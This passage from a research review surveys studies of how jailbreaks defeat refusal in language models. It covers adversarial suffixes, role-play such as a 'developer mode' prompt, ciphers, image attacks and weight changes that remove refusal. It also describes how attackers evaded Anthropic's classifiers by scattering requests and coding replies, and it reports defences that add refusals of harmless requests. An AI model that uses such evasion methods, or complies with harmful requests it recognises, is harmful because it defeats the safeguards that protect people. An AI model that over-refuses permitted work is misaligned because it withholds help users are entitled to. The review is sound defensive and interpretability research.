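The results may differ because the studies tested different models. Easily jailbroken models may have one weak defence that most attacks defeat in the same way, while better-trained models may have several defences that fail separately. The Llama results in the expanded vector study are evidence against this explanation, but they cover too few attacks to settle the question.

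### What makes a nonsense suffix work on other requests

In a third study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at a single attack family and asked why a suffix optimised for one request often works on others. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

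The analysis used three measurements to predict success: the refusal score of the plain request, the suffix's push (how far it lowers that score), and the size of any movement at right angles to the refusal direction. With all three in one statistical model, a stronger push made success more likely on all four language models and was the most important factor on three of them. When the other measurements were at their averages, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5 and about 3 on Llama 3.2.

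On Vicuna, the refusal score of the plain request mattered even more than the push. Sideways movement mattered much less, and it made success more likely on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but less likely on Vicuna and Llama 2.

This is good evidence that nonsense suffixes work largely by lowering the refusal score, because it comes from comparing successes with failures. But this explanation is much less complete for some models than others. The measurements accounted for about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2. When the researchers rewarded the search for finding suffixes with a stronger push on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% when the reward was too large. So the push has some causal effect on that model, though apparently a modest one.

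### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak written for one model often works on another, which might suggest that the models share a single weakness. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this transfer on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each prompt and had another model score them. An attack's strength was its average score over the ten replies, and its success depended on the highest score.

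Two models were compared using 10,000 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, the 100 nearest neighbours were found among the hidden states of each model. The similarity of the models was the number of neighbours the two sets shared, divided by the number that appeared in either set. If the sets share 60 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. The instructions were harmless, so this doesn't measure how similarly the models refuse.

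The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems helpful but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then made some pairs of models more similar by training one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained that model on its own earlier refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like going from 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that were strong on the retrained model worked better than before on the model it had imitated.

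Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. Their experiment suggests that ordinary representations matter, since the imitating model never saw the other model's response to a harmful request. However, retraining also changes which attacks count as strong. If it made the model harder to jailbreak, the attacks that still passed the threshold might be better in general and so work better on any target.

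Transfer between models also can't show that different attacks share a mechanism. Two models could have the same five unrelated weaknesses, and every attack that worked on one would then work on the other. The study would have to show that changing a model's representations affects all the attack families together. The published analysis pools the 33 strategies, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

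### Maps of attack families

Researchers often draw maps of a model's hidden states, and these can make attack families look very different. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and plot only the first few. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped seven attack families on Llama 3.1 8B. The families were in different places and spread out by different amounts, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. Dang and colleagues say that their maps can't establish whether the families share a safety direction, so these differences don't show that there are seven mechanisms.

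They are right to be cautious. The map keeps only three of 4,096 dimensions, chosen because the prompts vary a lot along them. Prompts in different styles or languages vary a lot for reasons unrelated to refusal, so the map might not show a small but consistent fall in the refusal score.

Maps of the change each attack causes have another problem, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average change first. Suppose one attack changes the hidden state by (−3, 2) and another changes it by (−3, −2). The average change is (−3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2). The map then shows two well-separated attacks and omits the −3 they share.

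The 2024 vector study illustrates why separate clusters prove little about whether attacks work differently. Ball and colleagues drew a map of this kind and found that prompts using the same attack clustered together. On the Vicuna models, attacks with similar meanings were also near each other. Yet vectors from one cluster stopped attacks from another.

Maps can also differ on where successful jailbreaks end up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful attacks are near harmless requests at layer 5 and in the same region as harmful ones by layer 15. The paper treats this as movement from a safe region to an unsafe one. But models normally refuse plain harmful requests, so an attack that ends up among them has succeeded without looking harmless at that layer. If this held in the full space as well as on the map, it would be evidence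 against the idea that attacks must hide the harm, because the model could represent the harm and still comply.

A sign of an attempted attack also isn't necessarily the reason it succeeds. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in all eight models it examined. These included models without chat training and models whose refusals had been removed by weight changes. In a model that doesn't refuse, the classifier can't be detecting the suppression of refusal. It may just be detecting the unusual wording of the prompts.

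### Is suppressed refusal a final common pathway?

Suppression of refusal is still the best candidate for a shared last step. Role-play, writing rules, demands for agreement and nonsense suffixes all produced vectors that also worked against the other attacks. Much of that effect came from a direction that can cause refusals. The suffix study found the same kind of change by a different method, and showed that it distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. These attacks more likely than not share a last step in the models tested, most of which are older.

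There is less support for the claim that one mechanism covers every attack. On MPT, the vectors still worked without the harmfulness direction. The suffix study left most of the variation on Llama 3.2 unexplained. Ciphers are the most important gap, and some results on defences suggest that cipher attacks behave differently from others. Dang and colleagues tested a method called CAST, which steers a model towards refusal when a prompt appears to meet a chosen condition. On Llama 3.1, CAST blocked every attack based on a well-known role-play character but no cipher attacks.

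CAST steers only the prompts it detects as harmful, so this sharp difference may reflect a failure to detect the cipher prompts rather than a difference in mechanism. Another steering method, AdaSteer, blocked 82% of the same cipher attacks, so ciphers may evade detection and still be vulnerable to a push towards refusal. In the invented example, such an attack would lower *H* so far that a detector based on *H* misses it, but adding enough to *R* would still stop it.

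How replies begin provides a different kind of evidence. If all jailbreaks worked only by getting the model past its usual refusal, they should mostly lead it to openings that would have led to a harmful answer even without the attack. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, using nine kinds of attack on recent Gemma and Qwen models. For each prompt, they took the 100 most likely first tokens of the reply, forced the model to start with each one, and sampled 100 continuations to see how many were harmful.

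They then took the cases where the most likely opening under attack led to a harmful answer at least half the time, and checked what the same opening did after the plain request. On Gemma 3, it also led to a harmful answer at least half the time after the plain request in only 19% of cases. In 38%, it was among the plain request's 100 most likely openings but reached that rate only under attack. In the remaining 43%, it wasn't among those 100 openings. Openings outside the 100 made up 76% of cases on Gemma 4, while openings within the 100 that reached that rate only under attack made up 57% on Qwen 3.8.

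Many attacks therefore both push the model towards an opening that was already dangerous and change what follows it. This counts against the view that the shared last step is only a change in the first word, but it doesn't rule out a shared loss of refusal that lasts through the whole reply.

The proportions need careful interpretation because an attack that asks for a reply in a particular data format, or puts the request in Classical Chinese, will naturally produce a first token that the plain request wouldn't. Zhou and Wang also pooled the nine attacks, so the models may differ partly because different attacks succeeded on them. They say that their categories describe what happens to the opening and don't identify why it happens.

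Existing methods could test the common pathway much harder. Researchers could build a vector only from role-play attacks, then subtract it from the model's activations on successful cipher attacks and on harmless requests in the same cipher. If the model then refused the harmful requests but still answered the harmless ones, the shared last step would extend to ciphers, the family most likely to be an exception. If it answered both, ciphers would probably need a separate explanation. If it refused both, subtracting the vector would have raised refusal in general.

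## Case studies of single jailbreaks and of altered models

Averages over many jailbreaks can hide differences between individual ones. Ball and colleagues suggested that diverse attacks may exploit a common mechanism, which is a global explanation, meant to hold across prompts. A local explanation covers why a particular model answered a single request, worded in a particular way. The two needn't conflict. If researchers explained a thousand jailbreaks one at a time and kept finding the same cause, they would also have a global explanation.

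### Undoing one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja built a method called LOCA, published in May 2026, that looks for a small set of internal changes that turn a successful jailbreak back into a refusal. Besides the refused request and its jailbroken version, it needs a sparse autoencoder to supply readable features. It has four steps:

1. Match the tokens. Both prompts end with the same few tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn, so LOCA pairs these one to one. For the rest, it repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until there is one for each token of the jailbreak.
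2. Rank the possible changes. For every feature at every token, LOCA estimates how much closer the model would get to refusing if that feature had its value from the plain request.
3. Make the top-ranked change and run the model again.
4. Recalculate the ranking and repeat, until the model's most likely first token is the one that opened the original refusal.

The estimate in the ranking step is a product:

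predicted effect = (effect of one unit of the feature) × (value in the plain request − value in the jailbreak)

"Effect" here means how much the change reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' first-token probabilities. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a "harmful request" feature by 1.5, and each unit restored reduces the divergence by 2. The predicted effect is 3. Another feature differs by 10, but each unit restored reduces the divergence by only 0.1, so its predicted effect is 1. LOCA therefore changes the harm feature first. It then recalculates the predicted effects, because features can overlap and restoring one may make restoring another much less effective.

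On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. Two older methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. The older methods average a feature's influence over all tokens and choose their changes all at once. LOCA did much worse when Kumar and Ahuja made it work the same way. LOCA needed more changes on other models, about nine on Gemma 3, ten on Qwen3 and twelve on Gemma 2.

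Six changes is strikingly few, but LOCA selects them from tens of millions of possibilities, given a prompt of several hundred tokens and a dictionary of over 100,000 features. Picking the best change at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest set, and many other sets might work equally well. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in their tiny networks, but its scale is much larger here.

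A more serious reason for doubt is that LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the request's tokens at random. If LOCA were reversing what the attack had done at each token, random matching should have hurt it. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information, so the choice of token would matter little. LOCA may then be restoring refusal by adding a general sign of harm, whether or not the attack had removed one from that token.

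The stopping rule also relies on a single token, so it fails when a refusal and a harmful answer open with the same word. That happened in 10% of the Llama pairs, mostly with a few attack types, including one that has the model refuse and then answer. Kumar and Ahuja checked whole replies to 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA still did better than the older methods.

### One role-play attack, explained twice

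Kumar and Ahuja studied a role-play prompt that told Llama it was in a privileged "developer mode" and got it to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One raised a feature that is active on harmful requests, at the token that marks the assistant's turn. The other lowered a feature associated with harmless requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. They conclude that the attack suppressed a sign of harm and also made the request resemble ordinary programming.

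The gap between the jailbreak's first-token probabilities and the refusal's was 0.77 after the harm feature was raised, and 0.04 after the coding feature was lowered. It presumably started above 4, because a separate run at layer 3 still had a gap of 4.03 after its first change. So raising the harm feature closed most of the gap, as a global explanation based on suppressed harmfulness would predict. That explanation would miss the effect of the coding feature.

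The run at layer 3 needed five changes and is much harder to interpret. The features it lowered respond to generic text, to website cookies and newsletters, and (twice) to writing about chemical companies. The model refused only after the last change, which raised a feature that is normally active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja accept that they have probably misread it. Because the changes restored refusal, something in them matters, but it can't be identified from the feature labels.

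Kumar and Ahuja argue for local explanations because different attacks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, but they don't test this. They list the features for one jailbreak and don't count how often any feature recurs across attacks.

LOCA would make it fairly easy to count the features that jailbreaks share. Suppose two role-play jailbreaks share three of their six features on average. If a role-play attack and a cipher attack also share three, the two families look alike, and if they share none, they probably differ. But the autoencoder might have split one concept into several features, so two explanations could list different features for the same concept. Transferring the changes themselves would be a better test, for example by checking whether raising the harm feature from the firearms case also restores refusal in a cipher attack.

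### A jailbreak with two causes in a row

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) traces a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map the features that led to a particular output token and the influences between them. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked the model to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the weapon. Haiku wrote the word, gave about a sentence of instructions, and then refused to continue.

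According to the graph, the model had not worked out the word before writing it. Separate groups of features each promoted one letter, and no feature for the weapon combined them, so there was nothing yet to trigger a refusal.

Once the model had written the word, features for the weapon became active, but features for making one did not. When the researchers artificially activated one of these "making" features, the model could refuse immediately. Activating general features for the weapon never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The researchers activated the "making" feature at ten times the level it later reached naturally, so the experiment is better evidence of what can trigger a refusal than of what was missing from the original response.

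Haiku then restated the request in its own words, and the "making" features rose to about 80% of their level on a plain request. It kept going, with only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse at that point, and refused when it began a new sentence. The researchers think the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence outweighed the refusal. They couldn't trace this fully because part of it seems to depend on changes in attention that their graphs leave out.

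This single jailbreak therefore used two mechanisms. It hid the harm and then, a few words later, outweighed a refusal that was already prepared. In Ross's terms it is multicausal, and a study that measured only the first token would have found only the first mechanism.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) added a simpler disguise for the same word, and Haiku refused the request. The researchers had expected this case to lie halfway between the plain request and the successful puzzle, but the graph contained no features for making the weapon, and the word seemed to directly activate the features for harmful requests. They reasoned that if the verb didn't matter, Haiku should also refuse a harmless question about detecting such a weapon. It did, in almost the same words, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to build one.

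Even refusals of nearly identical requests can have different causes. The researchers suspect that the spelling resembled attacks the model had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence. When they traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to capture.

### A shared pattern or a shared mechanism?

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern across seven attack methods and five models (two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Vicuna). They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, then checked how the probes classified jailbreaks. They also measured how strongly each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) pushed the output towards a refusal word such as "Sorry" or an agreement word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head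 pushed notably strongly towards refusal and another towards agreement.

They conclude that jailbreaks amplify the components that favour compliance and suppress those that favour refusal. *JailbreakLens* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported the same. The table gives the values for Llama 2 7B, scaled so that the agreement head scores 1 on safe prompts and the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful ones. The last column is the agreement head's score minus the refusal head's score.

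| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | −1.02 |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Request nested in another task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Encrypted request framed as code (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Nonsense suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
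| Altered prompt templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| Role-play found by a search (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.74 |

Every attack raises the difference, so in that sense the pattern holds. But the nonsense suffixes and GPTFuzz reach similar totals in different ways. The suffixes activate the agreement head and leave the refusal head at full strength, while GPTFuzz cuts the refusal head to 0.28 and barely changes the agreement head.

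The effect of an attack also depends on the model. GPTFuzz and the two attacks that nest or encrypt the request all left the refusal head at 1.00 on Vicuna 7B. The five models aren't very independent, because Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama and the important heads are in the same places in both.

On this evidence, "compliance up, refusal down" is mostly a shared description. A model that starts its reply by agreeing must have components that favour agreement over refusal, so researchers who look for them are almost certain to find them. The small number of heads that stand out is more informative, but He and colleagues measured these heads without resetting them to see whether refusals returned.

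Their table yields testable predictions. On Llama 2 7B, restoring the refusal head to its normal level should help against nested scenes but do almost nothing against nonsense suffixes, because the suffixes never lowered it. If so, the two attacks would differ even in this late component. Both could still reduce activation along the refusal direction, since this head is only one of many components that contribute to it.

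The study also compared the probes' ratings with the difference between the heads. Jailbreaks that the probes rated as safer tended to shift the heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model, which leaves about 38% to 59% of the variation unexplained. The probes still rated some successful jailbreaks as harmful. Many of these produced replies that opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, the reverse of what Haiku did. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strong for the first few tokens and then faded.

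### Images that stop a model from refusing

Adding an image to a harmful request can make models that accept both pictures and text more likely to comply. A blank image raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test set by 28% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model of this kind. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Earlier researchers had proposed that images stop the model from perceiving the harm.

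One paper on image jailbreaks criticizes earlier evidence for relying on requests whose harmful part had been moved from the text to the picture. The jailbreak might have been caused by the new wording rather than the image, and a picture can't easily convey something like fraud. The paper's experiments therefore kept the text openly harmful and varied only the image. In three models, simple probes on the middle and later layers could almost perfectly separate harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and harmful prompts that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

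Neither finding is conclusive. The harmless prompts came from a different collection, so the probes may have detected that collection's style. The list of warning phrases includes "please note that", which can also introduce statements that aren't warnings.

The intervention experiments are better evidence. Wei, Li and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction as the average hidden state for harmful prompts the model answered minus the average for those it refused. They then measured what share of the total length of an image's effect lay along this direction. The share was usually above 0.3 for harmful prompts the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless prompts.

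Subtracting only that part cut the jailbreak success rate on LLaVA from 84.9% to 12.4% for one set of openly harmful requests, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. Pushing refused prompts along the direction turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks. Directions computed from three datasets and three types of image had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7, so the result is fairly general for images.

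The same subtraction also helped when only the picture contained the harmful content, the case on which the rival theory was based. The jailbreak success rate fell from 67.7% to 3.6% on InternVL, the largest model, but only from 67.0% to 35.3% on LLaVA. LLaVA may have failed to perceive the harm in some of the remaining cases, in which case each theory would be right about some prompts.

The direction comes from comparing answered prompts with refused ones, so it may largely be a refusal signal with its sign reversed. If so, the result would be good evidence that image attacks share a last step, but it would not explain how a blank picture triggers that step. The result also can't be extended to text-only attacks, because the method measures only what an image adds.

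### Three ways of altering a model

Kabir and Tiganj (2026) asked a similar question about weight changes in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had lost their refusals through training to imitate harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, or removal of the refusal direction from the weights. On the two main tests, all three kinds of altered model scored close to the maximum for harmfulness.

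The models were quite different internally. The reward-trained models still rated harmful requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse, about as strongly as the original models did, but answered them anyway. The imitation-trained models largely stopped rating them that way. Removing the refusal direction weakened these ratings somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama. Hidden states also changed least in the reward-trained models and most in the imitation-trained models.

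Kabir and Tiganj then restored the original refusal direction. This repaired the models that had lost only the direction, partly repaired the reward-trained ones, and had almost no effect on the imitation-trained ones. Equally harmful behaviour can therefore result from different internal changes, and the same repair may not work for all of them.

They also added an instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

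| Model | Training | Without reflection | With reflection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reward | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | Imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama | Reward | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama | Imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works on reward-trained models, because those models still recognise harm, but has a negligible effect on imitation-trained ones. The Qwen results fit this very well, but the Llama results don't. Imitation-trained Llama improved slightly more than reward-trained Llama, even though it had lost most of its explicit judgement of harm.

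One possible reason is that imitation training had badly damaged Llama's general abilities. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a model that damaged may produce less harmful text simply because it can't follow a longer instruction. The claim that the models were equally harmful also depends on the test. On another set of harmful requests, imitation-trained Llama complied 46% of the time, compared with 81% for the reward-trained version.

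Imitation needed more training to reach similar harmfulness, and Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the extra training may have caused some of the damage. They tested two models and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. The broad finding that altered models can differ internally is well supported, but the classification into three kinds of failure is less so.

As a side effect of reward training, the models also stopped declining things they couldn't do. Llama went along with questions about invented people and things 97% of the time, up from 16%. Some further training on admitting its limits cut this to 2%, while its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. The model had relearned to decline impossible requests but not harmful ones, which helps to separate the two kinds of refusal.

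Altered models provide only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. A prompt changes only the model's input, whereas a weight change alters the computation and can produce hidden states that no prompt would produce in the original model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that any prompt works the same way as one of these three changes.

### Existence and frequency

One well-traced case can refute a claim about all jailbreaks. In the Haiku puzzle, the model began its answer before it recognised the request as harmful, whereas in the image attacks the model apparently recognised the harm and answered anyway. If both accounts are right, jailbreaks take at least two routes, and the claim that every success follows the same path from prompt to answer is false. Although the two cases involve different models, the Haiku trace contains both kinds of failure in a single reply, so it provides much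 of the evidence against the claim by itself.

These case studies are easier to reconcile with the claim that successful jailbreaks share a last step. Whether the model fails to recognise harm or recognises it but gives other considerations more weight, the refusal signal could end up too weak, relative to whatever favours answering, when the model picks its next word. A jailbreak that still succeeded after researchers restored the balance between the two would refute the claim, but none of these case studies reports one.

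Case studies are much worse at showing how common each route is, because researchers publish the cases they can explain. The Transformer Circuits Thread study states that it presents only examples where the method gave some insight, and its remark that different jailbreaks probably use different mechanisms is an expectation rather than a count. LOCA's test set has a related problem because it includes only successful attacks, and some methods succeed far more often than others.

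The resulting bias could be large. Suppose role-play and ciphers each account for 100 successful jailbreaks, and a tracing method gives a readable explanation for 60% of the role-play cases but 10% of the cipher cases. The published collection would then have 60 role-play cases and 10 cipher cases, so ciphers would appear to make up 14% of jailbreaks when the true share is half.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* compared 30 attack prompts on Llama 2 7B with harmless ones, but only four of the attacks worked, which limits what it can show about successful jailbreaks. Success was correlated with larger changes in the paths that information took through the model (correlation 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72), but showed no link with the suppression of features. This does not necessarily contradict JailbreakScope, because the comparison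 prompts were harmless requests, such as how to bake a cake. Features for refusing harm would hardly be active on those prompts, so an attack would have little to suppress. Switching off the three top-ranked features did not stop any of the four successful attacks.

Estimating how common each route is would require a random sample of successful jailbreaks on one model, including those that can't be traced to any route. Even then the estimate would be rough. If 5 of 20 sampled jailbreaks depended on the model not recognising harm, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%.

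## What defences and deployed systems show

The number of mechanisms behind jailbreaks doesn't determine how many defences developers need. One defence can work against several mechanisms if it acts at a point they all lead to, and a single mechanism can be serious enough to need several defences. There are examples of all four combinations of one or several mechanisms with one or several defences.

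| | One defence does most of the work | Several defences help |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Subtracting one direction stopped most image jailbreaks of LLaVA that used openly harmful text | Training gives a model backups for its one dominant refusal direction |
| Many mechanisms | A classifier blocks harmful answers, however the attacker obtained them | An agent needs separate protection for its plans, memory and answers |

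### Screening the whole exchange

A company that runs a model can use a classifier, usually a second model, to check each conversation and block anything harmful. This doesn't require an explanation of why the first model answered, so it can work against jailbreaks whose causes nobody has identified.

A classifier has to recognise harmful content to block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers beat an older Anthropic system that had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Others got the model to reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

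Paid testers then looked for methods to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
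| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

These counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, the second would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. They also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the last system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

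The last system starts with a linear probe on the hidden states of the model it protects. When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic, a classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors were more independent of the classifier's than two classifiers' errors were of each other. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing. The possibility of unrelated misses is a good reason to use several defences even if every jailbreak works in the same way.

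The probe's success does not contradict Kirch and colleagues' failures with held-out attacks, because their probes used only the prompt, whereas this one also monitors the answer as the model writes it, when there is harmful content to detect. Its test set was about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work Anthropic had kept out of the training data. In about 1.4% of them, the model gave a harmful answer that the probe missed. Different testers may still use the same kinds of attack, so this is a weaker test than leaving out a whole family of attacks. The result is good evidence that harmful answers about these weapons resemble each other inside the model, but that could be true whether jailbreaks produce them through one mechanism or many.

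Disguising an attack to get past screening can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49.0% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. An attack that evades the classifier may therefore produce worse instructions, though the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

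Mia and colleagues warned that screening an agent's final answer is not enough. They tested a defence called Self-Eval against three attacks on an agent, and it cut harmful final answers to zero under all three. But 94% of the agent's plans were unsafe under an attack on planning, and 96% of its stored notes were unsafe under an attack on memory.

### Several pathways for one weak point

Coalson and Hong (2026) start from the geometric account of jailbreaks in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They measured the signal along the refusal direction under six attacks: nonsense suffixes, role-play found by a search, rewriting by another model, human-written templates, persuasion and reversed word order. All six lowered the signal, by up to 83%. Reversing the word order disguises the request much as an encoding does, so this result extends the evidence for a shared last step to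 a kind of attack that Ball and colleagues' vector study hardly covered. However, the measurements are averages for each attack and don't compare successes with failures, and nobody restored the signal to see if refusals came back.

Coalson and Hong call ordinary models "fail-open", because they answer when their main refusal signal fails, like a lock that opens in a power cut. To make a model fail closed, they repeat three steps ten times:

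1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, using the search that Wollschläger's team developed.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, at all layers and tokens.
3. With those directions missing, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. With nothing missing, train it to answer 4,700 harmless ones as it did originally.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and the first two rounds find the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A harmful request at (3, 4, 2) then becomes (0, 0, 2) during training, so the model can refuse it only by using the third number.

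Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods. The best of the others was latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's hidden states to provoke harmful answers and trains it to resist. The gap between the two methods was not statistically significant. On Gemma 2 9B, their weak points were quite different:

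| Attack | No defence | Fail-closed | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 40.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Role-play found by a search | 81.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 32.0% | 3.0% | 17.5% |
| Human-written templates | 47.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Reversed word order | 82.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |

The fail-closed training used none of these six attacks, so in that sense they are all held out. But Coalson and Hong chose which version of each model to keep partly by how well it resisted five of them.

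The training did create backups. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed each time, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. The attacks weakened the first five directions by different amounts but never suppressed them all. The other five were almost inactive, so the trained model must also refuse through something these directions don't capture. The protection is incomplete, since a new search of the trained Llama model found a direction whose removal produced harmful answers 17% of the time.

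The main drawback is extra refusals. On 50 harmless requests that sound alarming, the share answered fell from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2, but only from 98% to 92% for Llama 3. All five models still answered at least 96% of ordinary instructions, and their average scores on general tests fell by less than a point.

Coalson and Hong take their results as support for the idea that refusal needs independent pathways. That may be right, but LAT did about as well without deliberately building such pathways. The exact success rates are also doubtful because they come from HarmBench, a widely used automated judge. *JailMeter* (2026) tested this judge on its own data, counting only complete answers as jailbreaks, and found that just 53% of the answers the judge flagged were real successes.

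### A defence without a fixed direction

Dang and colleagues, whose maps showed attack families in different places, built a defence that doesn't aim at any direction or region. TERM watches how widely the model spreads its attention. If a model divides its attention over *K* tokens in shares *p*, the spread, or entropy, is

entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p*) / log *K*

With four tokens, the entropy is 1 when attention is split equally and 0 when it all goes to one token. A split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives about 0.68.

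Some harmless prompts naturally spread attention widely, so TERM compares each prompt with itself. It measures the average entropy at one layer near the end of the prompt, then checks whether entropy rises above that level as the model writes. If it stays high, a control signal *C* climbs from 0 towards 1, and TERM multiplies whatever the layer adds to the most recent hidden states by

factor = 1 − *βC*, but never less than −1

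If *β* is 2 and *C* is 0.1, the factor is 0.8 and the layer works almost normally. If *C* reaches 0.75, the factor is −0.5, so the layer's contribution is halved and reversed.

The table shows attack success rates before and after adding TERM.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known role-play character | 43% → 11% | 8% → 0% | 94% → 17% |
| Role-play found by a search | 70% → 1% | 53% → 1% | 69% → 16% |
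| Cipher | 100% → 1% | 100% → 3% | 100% → 0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 40% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 10% → 8% |
| Jailbroken (a mixed set of attacks) | 39% → 2% | 54% → 4% | 43% → 13% |
| Other languages | 78% → 3% | 86% → 1% | 99% → 10% |
| Request nested in another task | 63% → 3% | 97% → 2% | 73% → 11% |

TERM also reduced refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama and from 13.7% to 6.8% on Gemma. Comparing each prompt with its own baseline seems to matter mainly for avoiding these refusals. Without the baseline, TERM still stopped 94% of attacks on Llama, but the model refused 78% of the harmless requests.

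The benefits were much smaller on some other models. Average attack success fell from 55% to 13% on Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 33% to 32% on the larger Qwen3 8B. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attacks designed to bypass TERM to future work.

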